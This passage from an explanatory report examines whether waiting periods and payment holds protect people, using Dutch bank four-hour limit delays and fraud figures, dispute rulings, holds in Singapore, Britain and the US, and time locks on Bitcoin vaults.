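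Florida's three-day wait is still in force, although the officials who would normally defend it agreed with its challengers in June 2026 that it was unconstitutional and asked a judge to approve a settlement ending its enforcement. The judge refused on 28 October because nobody had argued for the law, and invited the governor, the legislature and two gun-control groups to take part, according to Townhall's *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment* (2026). Colorado was defending its own three-day wait in court in August (Knighton, 2026, *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court*).

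Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, has been more tolerant of delays. It upheld a federal rule that allows a longer wait for some background checks. In September 2026 it struck down a ban on buying handguns in other states and distinguished the ban from that rule. One difference was that the ban was permanent, while the delay ends automatically after ten business days.

### What carries over to fraud

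The suicide research supports the first of the five ways a delay can protect someone, in which a dangerous state passes without anyone's help. It doesn't show how short a delay can be and still work, because the shortest gun wait in the data was 48 hours. The European rule on spending limits sets a delay of four hours, and Google's rule on apps sets one of 24. Most suicidal crises may pass within hours, but that is weak evidence of how long a frightened bank customer takes to calm down.

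Firearm waiting periods may also work partly because the buyer has to act again. In at least some states, the buyer pays, leaves, and must return to the shop to collect the weapon, so a buyer whose impulse has passed can stay home. The European rule on spending limits requires no such second step, so the firearm results may overstate what that rule would achieve.

Someone who plans ahead, however, can buy a gun early enough for the wait not to matter. The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) notes in its summary of the 2018 study that mass shootings usually take longer to plan than other homicides. A fraudster who expects a four-hour delay can likewise have the victim request a higher limit a day early. A waiting period also can't stop someone who already has a gun.

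Above all, no firearm study measures whether waiting still helps when someone keeps pressuring the person throughout the delay. The gun buyers in these studies mostly faced no such pressure. A man who buys a gun in despair may feel better two days later, with nobody telling him in the meantime that his life is hopeless. A fraud victim may hear from the attacker every few hours until the delay ends.

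## Have delays reduced payment fraud?

Dutch bank customers lost about half as much to callers posing as bank staff in 2025 as in 2022. Their banks had introduced a four-hour wait for higher transfer limits, but they had also lowered the standard limits and warned the public about the fraud, so the wait may have caused much of the drop or very little of it. In individual cases, fraudsters have waited out the four hours. Banks in Singapore, Britain, China and South Korea also delay payments, each in a different way.

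### The Dutch four-hour wait

ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, lets customers raise their daily transfer limit in its app up to €250,000, and the new limit takes effect four hours later. According to ABN AMRO's *Limits for making payments and withdrawing cash*, the bank agreed on this wait with other banks because scammers press people to transfer money quickly. The bank says experience has shown that four hours is enough for customers to check whether someone is scamming them, but it gives no figures.

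The wait restarts with every increase. A victim who has waited for a limit of €5,000 must wait another four hours for one of €20,000, so a fraudster can't start with a small request and quickly increase it. Any limit above €2,500 must also have an end date, after which the old limit returns. A customer who raised her limit to buy a car in March will be back to her usual one if a fraudster calls in June. The European rule on spending limits, by contrast, doesn't protect a customer whose limit is already high.

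According to ABN AMRO MeesPierson's *Contact and Service*, the bank sends a text message and a message through its own mail system after each change. A fraudster who controls the banking app can't stop the text from arriving, although he can still give the customer an innocent explanation for it.

The wait doesn't cover card limits, which customers can immediately raise to €50,000 a day for debit card payments and €10,000 for cash withdrawals. This is a gap because some fraudsters persuade people to give their card to a fake bank employee. *Rapportage 2025* (2026) describes this fraud. The report is by MOB, the national forum where banks, shops, consumer groups and the central bank discuss payments. A thief who had the card and PIN, and could talk the victim into raising her limits, wouldn't have to wait.

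Rabobank has the same four-hour wait but exempts payments to recipients that pose little risk of fraud, such as the tax office (Rabobank's *Check and change your daily limit*). The exemption spares honest customers some inconvenience without helping thieves. The bank recommends setting an end date for a higher limit but doesn't require one.

In 2024, the online bank Bunq introduced a 24-hour delay on payments it considers suspicious, after journalists found that dozens of its customers had lost millions of euros to scammers. Customers can cancel a payment during the delay. Grounds for suspicion include a recent change of limit, a login on a new device and a first payment to someone new, according to DutchNews.nl's *Online bank Bunq steps up security after scam claims*. The Dutch consumers' association welcomed the changes but thought 24 hours was long.

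### Dutch losses since 2021

The Dutch Banking Association (NVB) publishes yearly figures on fraud by callers posing as bank staff, which the Dutch call bank helpdesk fraud. MOB reproduces these figures in its annual reports. For 2021 to 2023, MOB gives only total and average losses, so dividing the total by the average gives the approximate number of victims.

| Year | Total losses | Victims | Average loss |
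|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €47.6 million | about 8,400 | €5,650 |
| 2022 | €50.9 million | about 12,300 | €4,150 |
| 2023 | €28.2 million | about 9,900 | €2,855 |
| 2024 | €22.7 million | about 6,900 | €3,300 |
| 2025 | €25.8 million | about 5,900 | €4,400 |

Betaalvereniging, the Dutch payments association, gives the same 2025 total in *Banks are calling out social media platforms for their role in fraud*, its summary of the NVB's announcement. DutchNews.nl's *Banks demand action from Meta, TikTok as fraud losses hit €26m* (2026) covers the same announcement and reports that the number of victims fell 14% in 2025, to just under 5,900.

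The sharpest change came in 2023, when losses fell by 45%. MOB attributed this to technical measures, naming lower standard limits for online transfers and the four-hour wait for raising them. It attributed a 20% fall in the number of victims to publicity campaigns, media coverage and the work of police and prosecutors.

The average loss fell by 31% that year. If it had stayed at €4,150, the roughly 9,900 victims of 2023 would have lost about €12.8 million more. That is a rough estimate of what the lower limits and the wait saved together, if they caused the whole fall in the average and had no effect on the number of victims.

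Both parts of that assumption are doubtful. The average loss had already fallen by 27% in 2022, according to MOB's *Rapportage 2022* (2023), so part of the 2023 fall may have continued an earlier trend. But some banks may have acted before 2023, which could partly explain the earlier fall. The wait could also reduce the number of victims, because a customer who realises within four hours that the caller is a fraud, before sending anything, is not counted as a victim. Campaigns could lower the average loss if they lead people to hang up after the first payment instead of the third.

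The effect of the wait is especially hard to separate from the effect of the lower limits, because each depends on the other. Suppose a customer has €20,000 in her account and is on the phone with a fraudster.

- If her limit is €1,000 but she can raise it immediately, he tells her to raise it and she loses everything.
- If increases take four hours but her limit is already €50,000, she has no need to raise it and also loses everything.
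- If her limit is €1,000 and increases take four hours, she loses at most €1,000 before the wait ends.

Neither the low limit nor the wait saves her anything on its own, but together they save her up to €19,000. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the saving comes from the wait. A bank could still measure what the wait adds once limits are low, but it would need to compare customers with the same low limits and different waits.

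The longer trend is less favourable to the wait. By 2025 the average loss had risen to €4,400, slightly more than in 2022, while the number of victims had fallen by about half. Total losses therefore fell only because fewer people lost money. If limits and waits mainly capped what each victim loses, the average should have stayed low.

The rise has at least two possible explanations. The measures may stop the easier frauds, leaving only victims deceived thoroughly enough to wait four hours and then send a large sum. Or fraudsters may have learned to plan around the wait. The yearly totals fit both explanations. MOB maintains that losses in 2025 would have been considerably higher without the standard limits and the wait, but it does not estimate the effect of either.

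Some banks now also let customers check in the app whether they are talking to a bank employee, and banks have worked with telephone companies to stop criminals from faking the bank's number. DutchNews.nl reports that the banks credit lower limits and these call checks for the fall in victims in 2025. The share of losses that banks repaid also fell, from 92% in 2021 to 45% in 2025, mainly because more cases fell outside their voluntary compensation scheme. Victims who expect no refund may be less likely to report the fraud, which would make the number of victims look lower than it is.

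NVB's *Werkprogramma 2026* appears to misstate the trend. Its review of 2025 credits a new campaign and new bank measures with a 20% fall in losses and 30% fewer victims, but those percentages match the changes from 2023 to 2024. Losses rose by 14% in 2025.

### Have fraudsters moved elsewhere?

A fall in one kind of fraud matters less if the same criminals switch to another. Reports to the Dutch fraud helpdesk rose by 60% in 2025, and reported losses rose by 30% to €68.5 million (Fraudehelpdesk's *Terugblik 2025*, 2026). The Dutch central bank counted €198 million in fraudulent payments of all kinds, 22% more than the year before (DNB's *More fraud in payments in 2025*). Bank helpdesk fraud is small by comparison, but these organisations count different things, so their totals can't be added or subtracted.

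The increases are consistent with fraudsters moving away from bank helpdesk fraud, but other frauds could have grown anyway. Losses from bank helpdesk fraud also rose in 2025, so criminals don't seem to have been abandoning it that year. Losses from phishing, stolen cards and misused card details fell from €9.9 million in 2022 to €7.7 million in 2023, when helpdesk fraud was falling fastest, which is some evidence against a shift to those frauds. Fraudsters could still have moved to fake investments and romance scams, which the NVB's figures don't cover.

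### Fraudsters who waited

Rulings by Kifid, the Dutch body that settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, show in detail how the wait can fail. Kifid (2026) ruled on the case of an 80-year-old customer of ASN Bank. On 18 March 2025 a man called her, claimed to work for the bank's fraud desk, and said that someone had hacked her. She gave him remote access to her iPad. The evening then went as follows:

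- 16:46: He calls.
- 17:03: Either he or she raises her transfer limit to €31,000. The bank immediately sends a text message and an email, saying that the new limit will apply from 21:01 until 23:59.
- 21:01: The new limit takes effect.
- 21:13: €30,000 moves from her savings account to her current account.
- 21:30: €29,400 goes to a stranger's account at another Dutch bank.

She called the bank the next day, but the receiving bank could no longer recover the money.

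The victim lost €29,400 even though the delay worked as designed, with two notices and a higher limit that expired the same night. The caller had arranged the higher limit 17 minutes into the fraud, so the wait began early, and the payment went out 29 minutes after it ended. Kifid pointed out that the notices contradicted his story, because he had promised to block her account and the bank was telling her that its limit had gone up. But she said she had been in a panic, and the contradiction could help only if she noticed it. The caller may also have been able to read the email on the iPad he was controlling.

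Kifid rejected her claim and counted the wait among the reasons the bank had done enough. A delay that fails to protect a customer can therefore still help the bank avoid repaying her.

A fraudster may also be able to keep a victim on the phone for four hours. Kifid's *Uitspraak 2023 0307 Bindend* (2023) concerns a woman who said that a fraudster had done so while she made as many as seven transfers. She argued that her bank should have imposed a four-hour wait before raising her limit, but by her own account the fraudster had kept her on the line for that long. The wait might still have saved her, since it may be harder to hold someone's attention while she waits than while she is busy making payments.

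According to the NVB, the victim is on the phone during 75% of fraudulent transfers. This supports the reasoning behind the delay, that most of these frauds depend on live coaching. It also suggests that banks could check for a call directly, and the NVB wants telephone companies to tell them when a customer is on one. The government is working on a change in the law to allow this.

### When the bank steps in

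Holds let a bank employee question the customer, but a fraudster can prepare her for the questions. Kifid (2025) dealt with a couple who banked with Rabobank and lost money in August 2024. A caller claiming to be from another bank, SNS, told the husband that he was helping the police set a trap for criminals, and that the couple would lose all their money if they didn't cooperate. On the caller's instructions, the husband installed an app that let the caller watch his phone, raised the limit on the Rabobank account to €50,000, and opened an account in his own name at Bunq. He moved €19,400 there in four payments on the same day.

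Rabobank's systems flagged the first payment, of €5,000, and the bank blocked the account. On the caller's instructions, the couple told a bank employee that nothing was wrong, so the bank lifted the block. It later stopped a payment of €4,700 despite their assurances and returned the money. The husband eventually grew suspicious and hung up. By then the thieves had withdrawn part of the money from Bunq, which had introduced its 24-hour hold on suspicious payments about two months earlier. Bunq returned another €3,166, which left the couple with a loss of €11,534.

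It's unclear whether the four-hour wait had any effect here. The payments may have fitted within the old limit, or the caller may have kept the husband occupied until the new one applied. The refusal to release the €4,700 did save money, even though the husband still believed the story. Compensation depended on the fraudster having posed as the victim's own bank, and Kifid rejected the couple's claim partly because they couldn't prove that the fraudster had used Rabobank's name or number.

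ING, another large bank, held a customer's money overnight, but this did not prevent the fraud. Kifid (2026) describes an elderly, recently widowed man whom fraudsters recruited into another fictitious police investigation in January 2025. They had him practise what he would say if the bank called. When ING blocked a transfer of €1,800 to a savings account at Bunq, he said he wanted Bunq's higher interest rate. An ING employee described the same kind of fraud to him and warned that criminals sometimes tell customers to lie to their bank. He stuck to his story, and ING let the payment through.

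ING blocked his account again later that day. This time it didn't believe him and told him to come to a branch in the morning. He went, gave the fraud department the same explanation over the phone, and said he could do what he liked with his money. ING unblocked the account and he made two more payments. Later that day he contacted the police to ask how the investigation was going and learned that there wasn't one. He claimed €83,800 from the bank and got nothing.

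The ING customer had a night to think, but he said the fraudsters had kept him busy for hours and left him no chance to talk to anyone else. He also argued that ING should have advised him to call his children. Kifid found that the bank had done enough by warning him. A hold that customers can end by insisting gives little protection when a fraudster has coached them to do so.

These Kifid rulings can't show how often waiting fails, because customers who discover the fraud during the wait have no loss to complain about. The cases do show that ordinary human fraudsters can outlast a four-hour wait or an overnight hold using fairly simple stories.

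### Twelve hours in Singapore

Singapore's largest bank, DBS, introduced longer waits on 7 March 2026. Customers must wait 12 hours before paying a new recipient, using a higher transfer limit or changing their email address or phone number, according to CNA's *DBS to impose 12-hour cooling period for raising daily transfer limits*. A 12-hour wait already applied to activating a digital security token, which customers use to approve transactions. Payments to existing recipients within the current limit go through as usual.

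A delay that covers only limits does not help a customer whose limit is already high. The wait on new recipients still protects her when a fraudster asks her to pay an account she has never paid before. DBS uses the contact details on file to alert customers to every pending change, so the wait on changing those details stops a thief from replacing the phone number first and receiving the alerts himself.

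DBS says the measure gives customers time to detect and stop "unauthorised activity", and it asks them to report any request they didn't make. This approach suits cases where a thief has stolen someone's login. But a victim who adds the recipient herself because she believes a scam caller will recognise the request as her own and see nothing to report.

Singapore's national scam losses are a poor baseline for judging the new waits. People lost more than S$450 million in the first half of 2025, in 19,665 reported cases, but many of the customers included in that figure were already subject to a delay because two other large banks, OCBC and UOB, had introduced similar waits in recent years. Since 2025, the big banks may also hold or reject a transfer from an account with at least S$50,000 if more than half the money would leave within 24 hours. Even a large fall in the national total after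 March 2026 could be due to that measure, better policing or changes in what scammers do.

Comparing banks would be more informative than the national total, which can't show differences between them. If fraud losses among DBS customers fell after March 2026 while those at OCBC and UOB stayed the same, the new waits would be a likely explanation.

### Holds and refunds in Britain

British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next working day. Since October 2024, they have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need the time to investigate. This gives a bank more time to reach a customer who isn't answering the phone, or to ask the police about the receiving account. The rule doesn't help victims whose transfers look ordinary.

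In the same month, October 2024, refunds became compulsory for most victims of authorised push payment fraud. Comparing losses before and after that month therefore can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated in July 2026 that losses had fallen by 21%, but it was evaluating the refund rules, not the power to hold payments. The two may be connected, since a bank that must repay its customers' losses has a stronger reason to stop suspicious transfers, but the 21% figure doesn't measure the effect of delays. Which? reports that losses across all types of fraud reached a new high in 2025.

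### Delays at the cash machine

China and South Korea have used delays at a different point in the payment. From December 2016, Chinese banks had to wait 24 hours before carrying out most cash machine transfers to someone else's account. The sender could cancel during that time, which protects victims who realise their mistake after sending the money. But a fraudster can avoid the delay by having the victim use a banking app instead.

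South Korea's delay applies to the recipient. When 1 million won or more arrives in an account by transfer, nobody can withdraw it from a cash machine for 30 minutes. If the victim realises the fraud and calls the bank within that time, the bank can freeze the money before an accomplice collects it. The delay doesn't inconvenience honest senders, because their payments arrive immediately. It also doesn't depend on keeping the victim and the fraudster apart. However, a fraudster can respond by keeping the victim on the phone for half an hour after she has paid, or by splitting the sum into amounts below the threshold.

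An evaluation of either rule would have to count fraud through every channel, because a fall in losses at cash machines could mean only that criminals had moved to phone apps, cryptocurrency or cash handed over in person.

### How well the evidence isolates the delay

The ASN Bank case best isolates the effect of the delay, because Kifid established when each step happened, and the notices and the wait both worked as intended. But it is only one case, and the delay didn't prevent the fraud, so it can't show how many people such delays protect.

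The Dutch yearly figures rank next. They cover thousands of victims, and losses fell steeply at about the time the banks acted. They are also the only figures here that might reflect the delay's overall effect, though mixed with the effects of lower limits, campaigns and policing. The Singaporean total ranks below them because it covers all kinds of scams and predates DBS's new waits. Frontier's estimate ranks last on this measure because it concerns a different policy, even if it captures the effect of refunds well.

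Dutch banks could probably produce much better evidence from their own records. A complainant in Kifid's *Uitspraak 2022 0172* (2022) said that ING had introduced its four-hour wait in 2020, while her own bank still had none. If banks adopted the wait in different years, researchers could compare their customers' losses before and after each change, as they have done with firearm waiting periods in American states. National losses rose in 2021 and 2022, but this doesn't show that ING's wait failed, because fraudsters could have concentrated on customers of other banks.

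Banks could also count the customers who request a higher limit and then cancel the request or report a fraud during the four-hour wait. Each fraud report would be a case where the wait gave someone time to stop the fraud.

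## Do delays stop human fraudsters who are willing to wait?

Delays alone usually don't stop fraudsters who are willing to wait. The caller who defrauded the ASN Bank customer had to keep her trust for less than five hours. Romance and investment fraudsters often keep a victim's trust for weeks or months, so a four-hour wait is little obstacle to them. Some longer holds have still saved large sums, because the bank refused to pay or because someone used the time to change the victim's mind. The evidence is mostly individual cases, many chosen by organisations that wanted longer holds.

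### How long these frauds last

Nobody reports how long the average fraud lasts, but the number of payments gives a rough idea. The figures below come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the trade association of British banks. The averages are its 2025 totals divided by the number of cases or payments.

| Type of fraud | Cases | Payments per case | Average payment | Average loss per case | Change in total losses since 2021 |
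|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake police or bank staff | 6,016 | 3.2 | £2,900 | £9,200 | −60% |
| Fake investment | 14,893 | 3.8 | £3,900 | £14,900 | +29% |
| Romance | 6,335 | 9.7 | £640 | £6,200 | +27% |

Romance fraud victims make three times as many payments as people who fall for a fake bank employee, and each payment is much smaller. UK Finance thinks this is because fraudsters build trust gradually and ask for small amounts at first. Its figures may understate the number of payments per victim, because it counts each bank account as a separate case. The bank TSB found that its customers made an average of 11 payments and lost £7,500 before discovering a romance fraud, according to FF News.

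Fraudsters do much of their waiting before the bank can see anything. *Combating romance fraud* (2025), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority of 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms, found that they often spend weeks or months on the relationship before asking for money. One victim then made 403 payments over a year. Another fraud cost £121,000 and continued for nearly 18 months after the victim's father reported it to a bank branch, which did nothing because he had no authority over the account.

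Losses to fraudsters posing as police or bank staff have fallen by more than half since 2021, while losses to investment and romance fraud have reached record highs. UK Finance credits publicity campaigns and payment warnings for the fall, and blames social media advertisements for the rise in investment fraud. The same pattern would also be expected if banks' defences worked mainly against hurried frauds, but some investment fraudsters hurry their victims too, by cold-calling them and claiming that an offer is about to expire.

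The banks' figures also understate romance fraud. City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* puts the 2025 total at more than twice UK Finance's £39.2 million. UK Finance counts only bank transfers that victims authorised, but some victims pay in cash, by card or with gift cards. The police add that fraudsters often combine romance with a fake investment, so some cases that banks record as investment fraud may have begun on a dating site.

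### Payments too ordinary to delay

The average romance payment of £640 would fit within a daily limit of €1,000, so a victim could send it without raising the limit, and the four-hour wait would never apply. The victim who made 403 payments lost about £72,000, an average of roughly £180 per payment, and the bank later admitted that it had missed the pattern. A wait before paying someone new might delay the first transfer but not later ones to the same person. The FCA found that banks are also less likely to question payments to a recipient they have come to trust.

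A case in Alberta, Canada, shows how much money can leave an account this way. Starting in March 2018, fraudsters persuaded an 81-year-old TD Bank customer to visit the bank 26 times in ten months for bank drafts, a kind of guaranteed cheque. According to Investment Executive, she lost C$241,730 to a series of scams that included a fake lottery and false demands from the tax agency. That is about C$9,300 per visit, and Western Standard reports that the transactions stayed just below C$10,000, the amount at which Canadian banks must file a report under money-laundering law.

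If TD had made her wait four hours for every draft, she would have spent 104 hours waiting over ten months, and the fraudsters could have carried on as before. A rule based on the running total of her withdrawals would have been more useful. It could have triggered a hold after three visits, when she had taken out nearly C$28,000, even though no single draft looked alarming. Such a rule would also catch people renovating a house, so someone at the bank would have to ask what the money was for.

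The bank did have 26 chances to ask the customer why she was withdrawing the money. When she sued, a judge criticised its apparent position that it owed her "no duty of care at all" to find out. From July 2027, Canadian banks will need a customer's consent before enabling electronic transfers on an account, as well as procedures for investigating suspicious transactions. The consent rule wouldn't have helped this customer, who used bank drafts, but an investigation might have.

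### Victims who mislead their bank

In 42% of the cases the FCA reviewed, the victim misled the bank about the payment, often under the fraudster's influence. Some told the bank they had met the fraudster in person or had known them for years, and one produced forged documents. Like the Kifid rulings, the review leaves out frauds that failed. Customers who tell the truth are easier to protect, so the share among all targets is probably lower than 42%.

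Telling the bank the truth didn't always protect customers. One customer told staff that a partner in the military could accept money only as cryptocurrency sent to Iraq, and showed them screenshots of the conversation. Staff spoke to the customer four times without recognising the fraud. Another victim sent £190,000 abroad in 15 payments from a branch, supposedly to buy property. Staff didn't ask for documents or question why the money was going to accounts in several names. A longer delay would have made little difference in either case, because staff already had the clues.

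Even when a bank recognises the fraud, the victim may not believe it. In a paper for the British Treasury using 2021 data, UK Finance explained that victims of romance fraud may have been talking to the fraudster for a long time and find it hard to accept that the relationship is false. Banks therefore need to approach them several times and often have to involve the police. Warnings alone often fail with victims of investment fraud too.

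The paper describes a 76-year-old woman who answered a newspaper advertisement about bitcoin and lost £262,000. Her bank blocked her account several times. Each time, she went to the branch, confirmed the payments were genuine and had the block removed. Police officers also came to the branch, but she kept paying. The bank believed the law didn't allow it to hold her money any longer.

She realised it was a fraud only when the fraudster stopped replying. His attention apparently helped keep her convinced through the blocks, the warnings and the police visit. If so, a delay could work much better when the fraudster loses contact with the victim than when he keeps talking to her, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

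### When someone uses the time

Two other cases in the Treasury paper ended better. In one, an 82-year-old woman wanted to give a friend £475,000 to buy a house. He had promised to leave her the money in his will if he died first. Her bank recognised a romance scam and refused. She kept calling with new proposals, including a joint mortgage and buying the house herself for him to live in. She then asked the bank to return the money to the investment bank it had come from so she could pay him from there, but the investment bank also refused. Police visited her at home and contacted her family, who convinced her to break off contact with him.

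No fixed delay would have been enough for her, because she was still looking for ways to pay after many conversations. She kept her savings because two banks refused to send them, which gave her family time to get involved. If either bank had agreed to send the money after a waiting period, she would probably have lost it.

In the other case, a man insisted on making an investment his bank considered suspicious. He refused to come to a branch, so the bank sent a police officer to his home. The officer concluded it was a scam, but the man still wanted to pay. His wife, who hadn't known about the investment, asked the officer to return the next day, when their son would be visiting. After the second visit, the man recognised the risk and thanked the bank. One extra day was enough here because his son could be there.

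UK Finance chose these cases to argue that banks should be allowed to hold payments for longer, so they are not a representative sample. But they show that a victim who rejects a warning one day may accept it the next day from someone else. The FCA's review includes similar successes. One bank employee gave a customer examples of romance scams to compare with her own experience, then called again later. By then the customer had become suspicious, and the bank prevented further losses. Other employees exposed the fraudster's false story by helping customers search for his photographs online or check his claims.

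These interventions gave the victim new information from someone other than the fraudster. An automated message asking her to wait would not have done that. The FCA criticised one firm whose heavy reliance on standard scripts in its chat service led to poor results in nearly all of the firm's cases that the regulator examined.

Police involvement helps only some victims. British bank staff can call the police to a suspected fraud through a scheme called the Banking Protocol. According to UK Finance's 2026 report, it prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, from about 12,000 emergency calls. That total doesn't show how many of the customers later paid the fraudster another way. Banks told the FCA that a visit doesn't always work while the customer is still under the fraudster's influence. After repeated efforts failed, one firm closed a victim's account, which protected her money only if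 she didn't pay from somewhere else.

### How much time a bank needs

Most alerts don't take long to resolve. One bank in UK Finance's Treasury paper was willing to hold payments for as long as it had concerns. It resolved 92% of the alerts that turned out to be scams the same day, 2% the next day and 5% later. A long hold therefore matters in only a few cases, but these may include some of the largest losses, since UK Finance says investment and romance frauds are the most likely to need extra time.

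Another bank never held a payment beyond the next day. Of every 100 alerts, it resolved 62 by then and cancelled the other 38 payments. Customers resubmitted eight of those payments. The other 30 were not resubmitted, and the bank couldn't tell whether those customers had changed their minds or paid through another company. Some of the payments may also have been legitimate.

A one-day hold followed by cancellation would look very effective if most of the 30 customers had abandoned a fraudulent payment. Like the British rule on gambling limits, it leaves the protection in place unless the customer acts again. But the FCA found that some victims start paying from another bank, and that fraudsters sometimes tell them where to open the account, so a bank can record a prevented fraud while the victim loses the same money elsewhere.

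The paper recommended more time than the law then allowed. The 72-hour extension British banks have since gained would have been more than enough for the man whose son was visiting the next day, but it may be too short for victims who need repeated contact. One firm in the FCA's review called a victim 11 times over six weeks, though the FCA doesn't report whether those calls prevented any payments.

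### American holds that last for months

Stockbrokers in the United States can hold a suspicious withdrawal for much longer. Rule 2165 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms, lets a firm hold a withdrawal or a trade if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting the customer. The rule covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment that prevents them from protecting their own interests.

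The first stage of a hold lasts 15 to 25 business days, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026). The firm can add 30 more if it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court and still believes exploitation is taking place. The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or 11 weeks, although an authority can ask for longer. Before March 2022 the limit was 25 business days, and firms could hold only withdrawals, according to Cadwalader's *FINRA Amends Rule Protecting Seniors From Financial Exploitation* (2022).

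FINRA now wants to allow holds of up to 145 business days (29 weeks). A firm could extend a hold three more times, by 30 business days each, if it had asked the authority about the case, received no answer and still believed exploitation was continuing. At the first of these extensions, it would have to tell everyone authorised to use the account and usually the customer's trusted contact, a person named in advance whom the firm can call if it is worried.

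The main reason for the change is that investigations are slow. Firms told FINRA that adult protective services, the state agencies that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults, often hadn't finished when a hold expired, and sometimes hadn't replied. The agencies' national association says financial cases can take more than a year, so some investigations would outlast even the new maximum hold. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, supports the longer limit for the same reason.

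FINRA also cites a 2020 survey of its member firms, when the limit was still 25 business days. About 53% of responding firms had been unable to resolve at least one matter in that time. Among firms reporting on these slower matters, 59% said the matters took 51 to 100 business days on average. FINRA infers that most matters end within the current limit of 55 business days, but the survey counted firms rather than matters, so a firm with one slow case counted the same as a firm where every case was slow.

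The survey measures how long cases take, not whether longer holds save more money. The evidence on savings is thin. Federal Register (2021), the notice on the previous extension, lists four losses that firms prevented with holds, according to FINRA: $200,000 in a scam about a lawsuit, $60,000 in a romance scam, $50,000 that a brother-in-law was trying to take, and $10,000 in a lottery scam. These examples show that holds can work against frauds that don't depend on a single urgent call. We can't tell from them how many holds failed, or how many customers moved their money elsewhere after a hold ended.

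A second proposal, Rule 2166, would allow a shorter hold for customers of any age when a firm reasonably believes that fraud is under way. *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA first suggested five business days, then raised this to ten in the version it sent to the SEC in August 2026, after firms and investor groups asked for more. The extra week would give firms a better chance to investigate, reach the customer and perhaps arrange to meet in person.

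The shorter hold depends on persuading the customer. FINRA wants firms to speak to her away from the fraudster's influence and explain the type of scam they suspect, but the rule doesn't stop him from calling her that evening. If she still believes the fraudster after ten business days, she can go ahead unless an authority or court extends the hold. The longer hold under Rule 2165 can protect her even if she never changes her mind, provided an agency or court acts before it ends.

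Neither rule would require a firm to hold anything. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, calls this permissive wording its main concern with FINRA's rules on protecting older customers. Other critics worry that firms will hold money too readily. Singer objects that the proposal gives a customer no quick way to challenge a hold, even if he demands his money at once and produces medical evidence that he has no impairment.

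A hold of 29 weeks could last longer than the fraudster had spent winning the victim's trust. Some human fraudsters might give up rather than keep up a false relationship for that long without being paid, but FINRA's evidence doesn't measure this. The wait also gives relatives more time to notice the fraud, if the firm knows whom to call. Only 42% of American investors say they have named a trusted contact, and 81% of those without one don't remember anyone asking them to.

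## What do time locks on crypto wallets stop?

A time lock can stop a thief who has stolen the key to a crypto wallet if someone notices the withdrawal and cancels it before the delay ends. The delay won't stop a thief who stays hidden until the owner withdraws money herself, but releasing the money in small portions limits how much he can take. A time lock on its own does little to protect an owner whom a fraudster has persuaded to withdraw the money.

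People who store their own bitcoins have no bank or broker to place a hold for them. They control the coins with a private key, a secret number that authorises payments. Anyone who copies the key can send the coins away, and nobody can reverse the payment. Any delay has to come from the wallet itself.

### How a vault works

A vault delays withdrawals and lets the owner redirect the money during the delay. The researchers Malte Möser, Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer proposed vaults in 2016, but their version needed a change to Bitcoin's software that never happened, according to CoinDesk's *The 'Vault' Is Back* (2019). In *Bitcoin vaults with anti-theft recovery/clawback mechanisms* (2019), the developer Bryan Bishop showed how to build a vault without that change.

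The owner has a spending key, which she uses regularly, and a recovery key, which she keeps offline for emergencies. Suppose she puts 100 bitcoins into a vault with a seven-day delay. A withdrawal then works as follows:

1. She publishes a withdrawal transaction that she prepared when she set up the vault. It appears in Bitcoin's public record, and the seven days begin.
2. During those seven days, the spending key can't move the coins. But she can immediately redirect them to a separate wallet that only the recovery key controls.
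3. If nobody has redirected the coins after seven days, the spending key can send them anywhere.

The owner can set up the delay without relying on a company to enforce it, by signing the permitted transactions in advance and then deleting the signing key so that nobody can sign a different one. A thief who recovers the deleted key can bypass the delay. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (Swambo, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends spreading such keys over several devices, so that one faulty deletion isn't enough to break the vault.

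Suppose a thief copies the spending key and the prepared withdrawal transaction. He publishes the withdrawal on Monday but can't touch the coins until the following Monday. Before then, the owner sees a withdrawal she didn't request and sends the coins to the recovery wallet, so the thief gets nothing. Bishop expected this prospect to discourage many thieves from trying.

A time lock only helps if someone is watching for withdrawals during the delay. The owner can't check Bitcoin's public record day and night, so she needs a watchtower, a program that monitors the network for withdrawals from her vault. Some watchtowers only alert the owner. Others can redirect the coins themselves, but the owner must tell them in advance which withdrawals are genuine. Swambo and colleagues recommend running several watchtower computers, because only one has to work, and having several ways to reach the owner.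 A thief who has the spending key and the prepared withdrawals, and can also silence the watchtower, can wait out the delay and take everything. The alert only has to reach someone who can act on it, so it doesn't have to be public, as Peter Todd pointed out in an exchange with Bishop.

The recovery key is another weak point. A thief who has stolen it could send the owner a false alarm through a hijacked watchtower. She would then move her coins to the recovery wallet for safety, and the thief would take them from there. The bank caller's "safe account" trick works the same way, but here the thief uses the vault's own emergency procedure.

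*Bitcoin covenants unchained* (2020) offers a remedy in which the recovery key can only put the coins back into the vault. Even a thief with both keys can't take control of the coins, because the owner can return them to the vault each time he tries to withdraw them. But he can presumably block her withdrawals in the same way, so she may be unable to spend her coins.

Bishop's design also lets the owner return coins to the vault. In his example, the spending key works 30 days after a withdrawal starts, but the transaction that returns the coins works after 10 days, so the owner has 20 days to use it before the thief can spend anything. Any four of seven chosen people can step in after one day. As a last resort, a final key can destroy the coins immediately, which denies the thief his profit but doesn't recover the owner's money.

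### A thief who waits for the owner

Later the same day, Bishop described one of the biggest problems with his proposal. A thief could steal the spending key without anyone noticing and wait for the owner to start a genuine withdrawal. For example:

- 1 March: The thief copies the spending key. He doesn't use it, so nothing appears in Bitcoin's public record.
- 10 June: The owner starts withdrawing all 100 bitcoins to buy a house. Her watchtower alerts her, but she recognises her own request and ignores the alert.
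- 17 June: The delay ends, and the thief sends the coins to himself before she can use them.

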